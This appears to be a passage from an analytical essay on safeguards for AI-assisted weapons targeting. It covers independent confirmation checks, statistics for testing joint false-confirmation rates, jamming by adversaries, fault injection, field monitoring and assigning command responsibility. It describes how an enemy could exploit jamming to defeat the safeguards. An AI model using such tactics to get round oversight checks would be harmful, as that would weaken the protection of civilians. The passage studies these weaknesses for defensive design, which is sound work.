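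Requiring several good readings in a row prevents almost all accidental recoveries. If jamming leaves one reading in ten clean by chance, a weapon that needs only one clean reading has a 90% chance of regaining permission within 22 readings. The chance that any given ten readings in a row are all clean is one in ten billion. But an enemy who controls the jammer can switch it off for ten readings and feed the weapon a decoy. The requirement is therefore a weak safeguard against deliberate interference unless a second source also confirms the target.

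### Ways to show independence

A dependency audit comes first because it is cheap. Auditors trace each check's sensors, records, software, training data, clocks and suppliers, and look for anything the checks share. Ghanem suggests requiring suppliers to disclose how much their training data overlap, and planting marked items in public sources to see which models learn them. An audit can prove that two checks are connected, but not that they are independent.

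Only paired tests measure joint errors directly. If the true rate of joint false confirmation is *q*, the probability of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, this falls to 5% after about 30,000 trials, so that many representative trials without a joint failure would support a rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. If one joint failure occurred, the testers would need about 47,000 trials in all to support the same claim.

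Two fully independent checks that each falsely confirm 1% of harmless objects would fail this test 95% of the time, because they would make three joint errors in 30,000 trials on average. Even a pair with a true joint error rate of 1 in 100,000 would fail about a quarter of the time.

The trials also have to be separate events. A camera recording 30 frames a second produces 30,000 images in under 17 minutes, but if they all show one helicopter, they count as little more than one trial. Testers can save effort by concentrating on hard cases. If hard cases make up 1% of the cases the weapon will meet, and the two checks never err together on easy ones, then about 300 hard cases without a joint failure give the same assurance as 30,000 ordinary ones. This depends on both assumptions. In a theatre where 10% of cases were hard, the same result would support a joint failure limit of only 1 in 1,000.

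Butler and Finelli explain why testing can't go much further. If a system must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions, testing one copy until its first failure would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Engineers are therefore tempted to test each component separately and multiply the failure rates, which works only if the components fail independently. Butler and Finelli give the example of three programs that each fail once in 10,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together about three times in 100 million hours. If they actually failed together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably show no joint failures, yet the calculated rate would be more than 300 times too low.

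They conclude that experiments can disprove independence when joint failures are common but can't establish it for extremely reliable systems. A regulator should therefore choose a limit that testers can check directly, such as 1 in 10,000, and reject claims of 1 in 100 million that come from multiplying two test results. That rate may be uncomfortably high for a weapon that many units use every day. The remaining options are to use the weapon where civilians are rare or to accept that nobody can demonstrate the desired level of safety.

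Testers can inject faults to find connections between checks that ordinary trials may miss. They could shift the radar track by 500 metres, feed one check an expired flight plan or set its clock wrong, and see whether the other check's answer changes too. They could also slip known errors into an operator's normal work. Ghanem proposes comparing how often a reviewer overrides the machine with how often the machine is known to be wrong. If the recogniser errs in 2% of cases and the operator has never overridden it, she isn't providing a check. For jamming, Oktenli wants testers to plot the weapon's permissions throughout an attack and see whether they are restored too early. He notes that the Pentagon's test manual already calls for testing under electronic attack and degraded conditions but doesn't explicitly call for measuring permissions over time.

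After fielding, the armed force should log each check's answer separately. If each check errs with probability *p* and the correlation of their errors is ρ, they disagree in a share 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − ρ) of cases. With 1% error rates, this gives 198 disagreements in 10,000 cases if the checks are independent and 119 if the correlation is 0.4. A fall in disagreement could mean that both checks have improved or that they have become more alike, so it should prompt a new paired test. Ghanem recommends measuring again whenever either model changes, and keeping the test cases secret and rotating them so an adversary can't prepare for them.

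### Objections and replies

Military planners will object that confirmation is too slow. The US targeting doctrine of April 2026 expects AI to shorten the "sensor to shooter cycle" and increase the tempo of operations, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The best reply is that the second check can be automatic. Two automatic checks can run at the same time, so confirmation adds only the extra time the slower one needs. This doesn't help if the second sensor can't yet detect the target, so the requirement needs an exception for the last seconds of ship defence, but not for planned strikes.

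A more serious problem is that if every check must agree, an enemy can protect an area from all attacks by jamming one check. Oktenli replies that leaving the weapon's permissions unchanged when a check is jammed "simply converts uncertainty into permission". He would let a jammed munition keep navigating, tracking and relaying data, and would let it attack some types of target if several independent sensors on board still agreed. His argument is convincing for a munition that can wait, but much less so for a ship under attack.

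A spare third check would help because it could replace a check that reported being jammed, and both working checks would still have to agree. Nobody could use the spare to outvote a working check that had returned a no. But the enemy could choose which check to jam and force the weapon to rely on its weakest pair, so testers would have to measure every pair.

A second check also adds software, links and maintenance, and the weapon can't fire when the check is out of order. If the second check in the earlier example were available only 90% of the time, the pair would miss about 19% of threats instead of 9.75%, and operators would be tempted to bypass it. The best design keeps the second check simple and allows it only to block a launch. For example, a receiver that detects civil aircraft transponders can't launch anything if it breaks. It wouldn't protect an air ambulance whose transponder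 had failed, but its faults are much easier to find than those of a second recogniser.

Finally, two checks may leave nobody feeling responsible. The first operator may relax because a second will look, and a commander can defend a bad strike by saying that both checks approved it. Some relaxation would be tolerable if the checks were independent. If the first check's rate of false confirmation tripled to 3%, the pair would falsely confirm only 3 harmless objects in 10,000, compared with 100 for the original single check. To make responsibility clear, Ghanem's framework assigns a named owner who sets the limits, accepts the remaining risk and answers for the outcome even when the machine acts alone. For a weapon, that should be the commander who authorised its use, while a separate official answers for whether the second check was working and independent. Agreement between the checks would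 be evidence that the commander had taken care, but the decision would still be the commander's.
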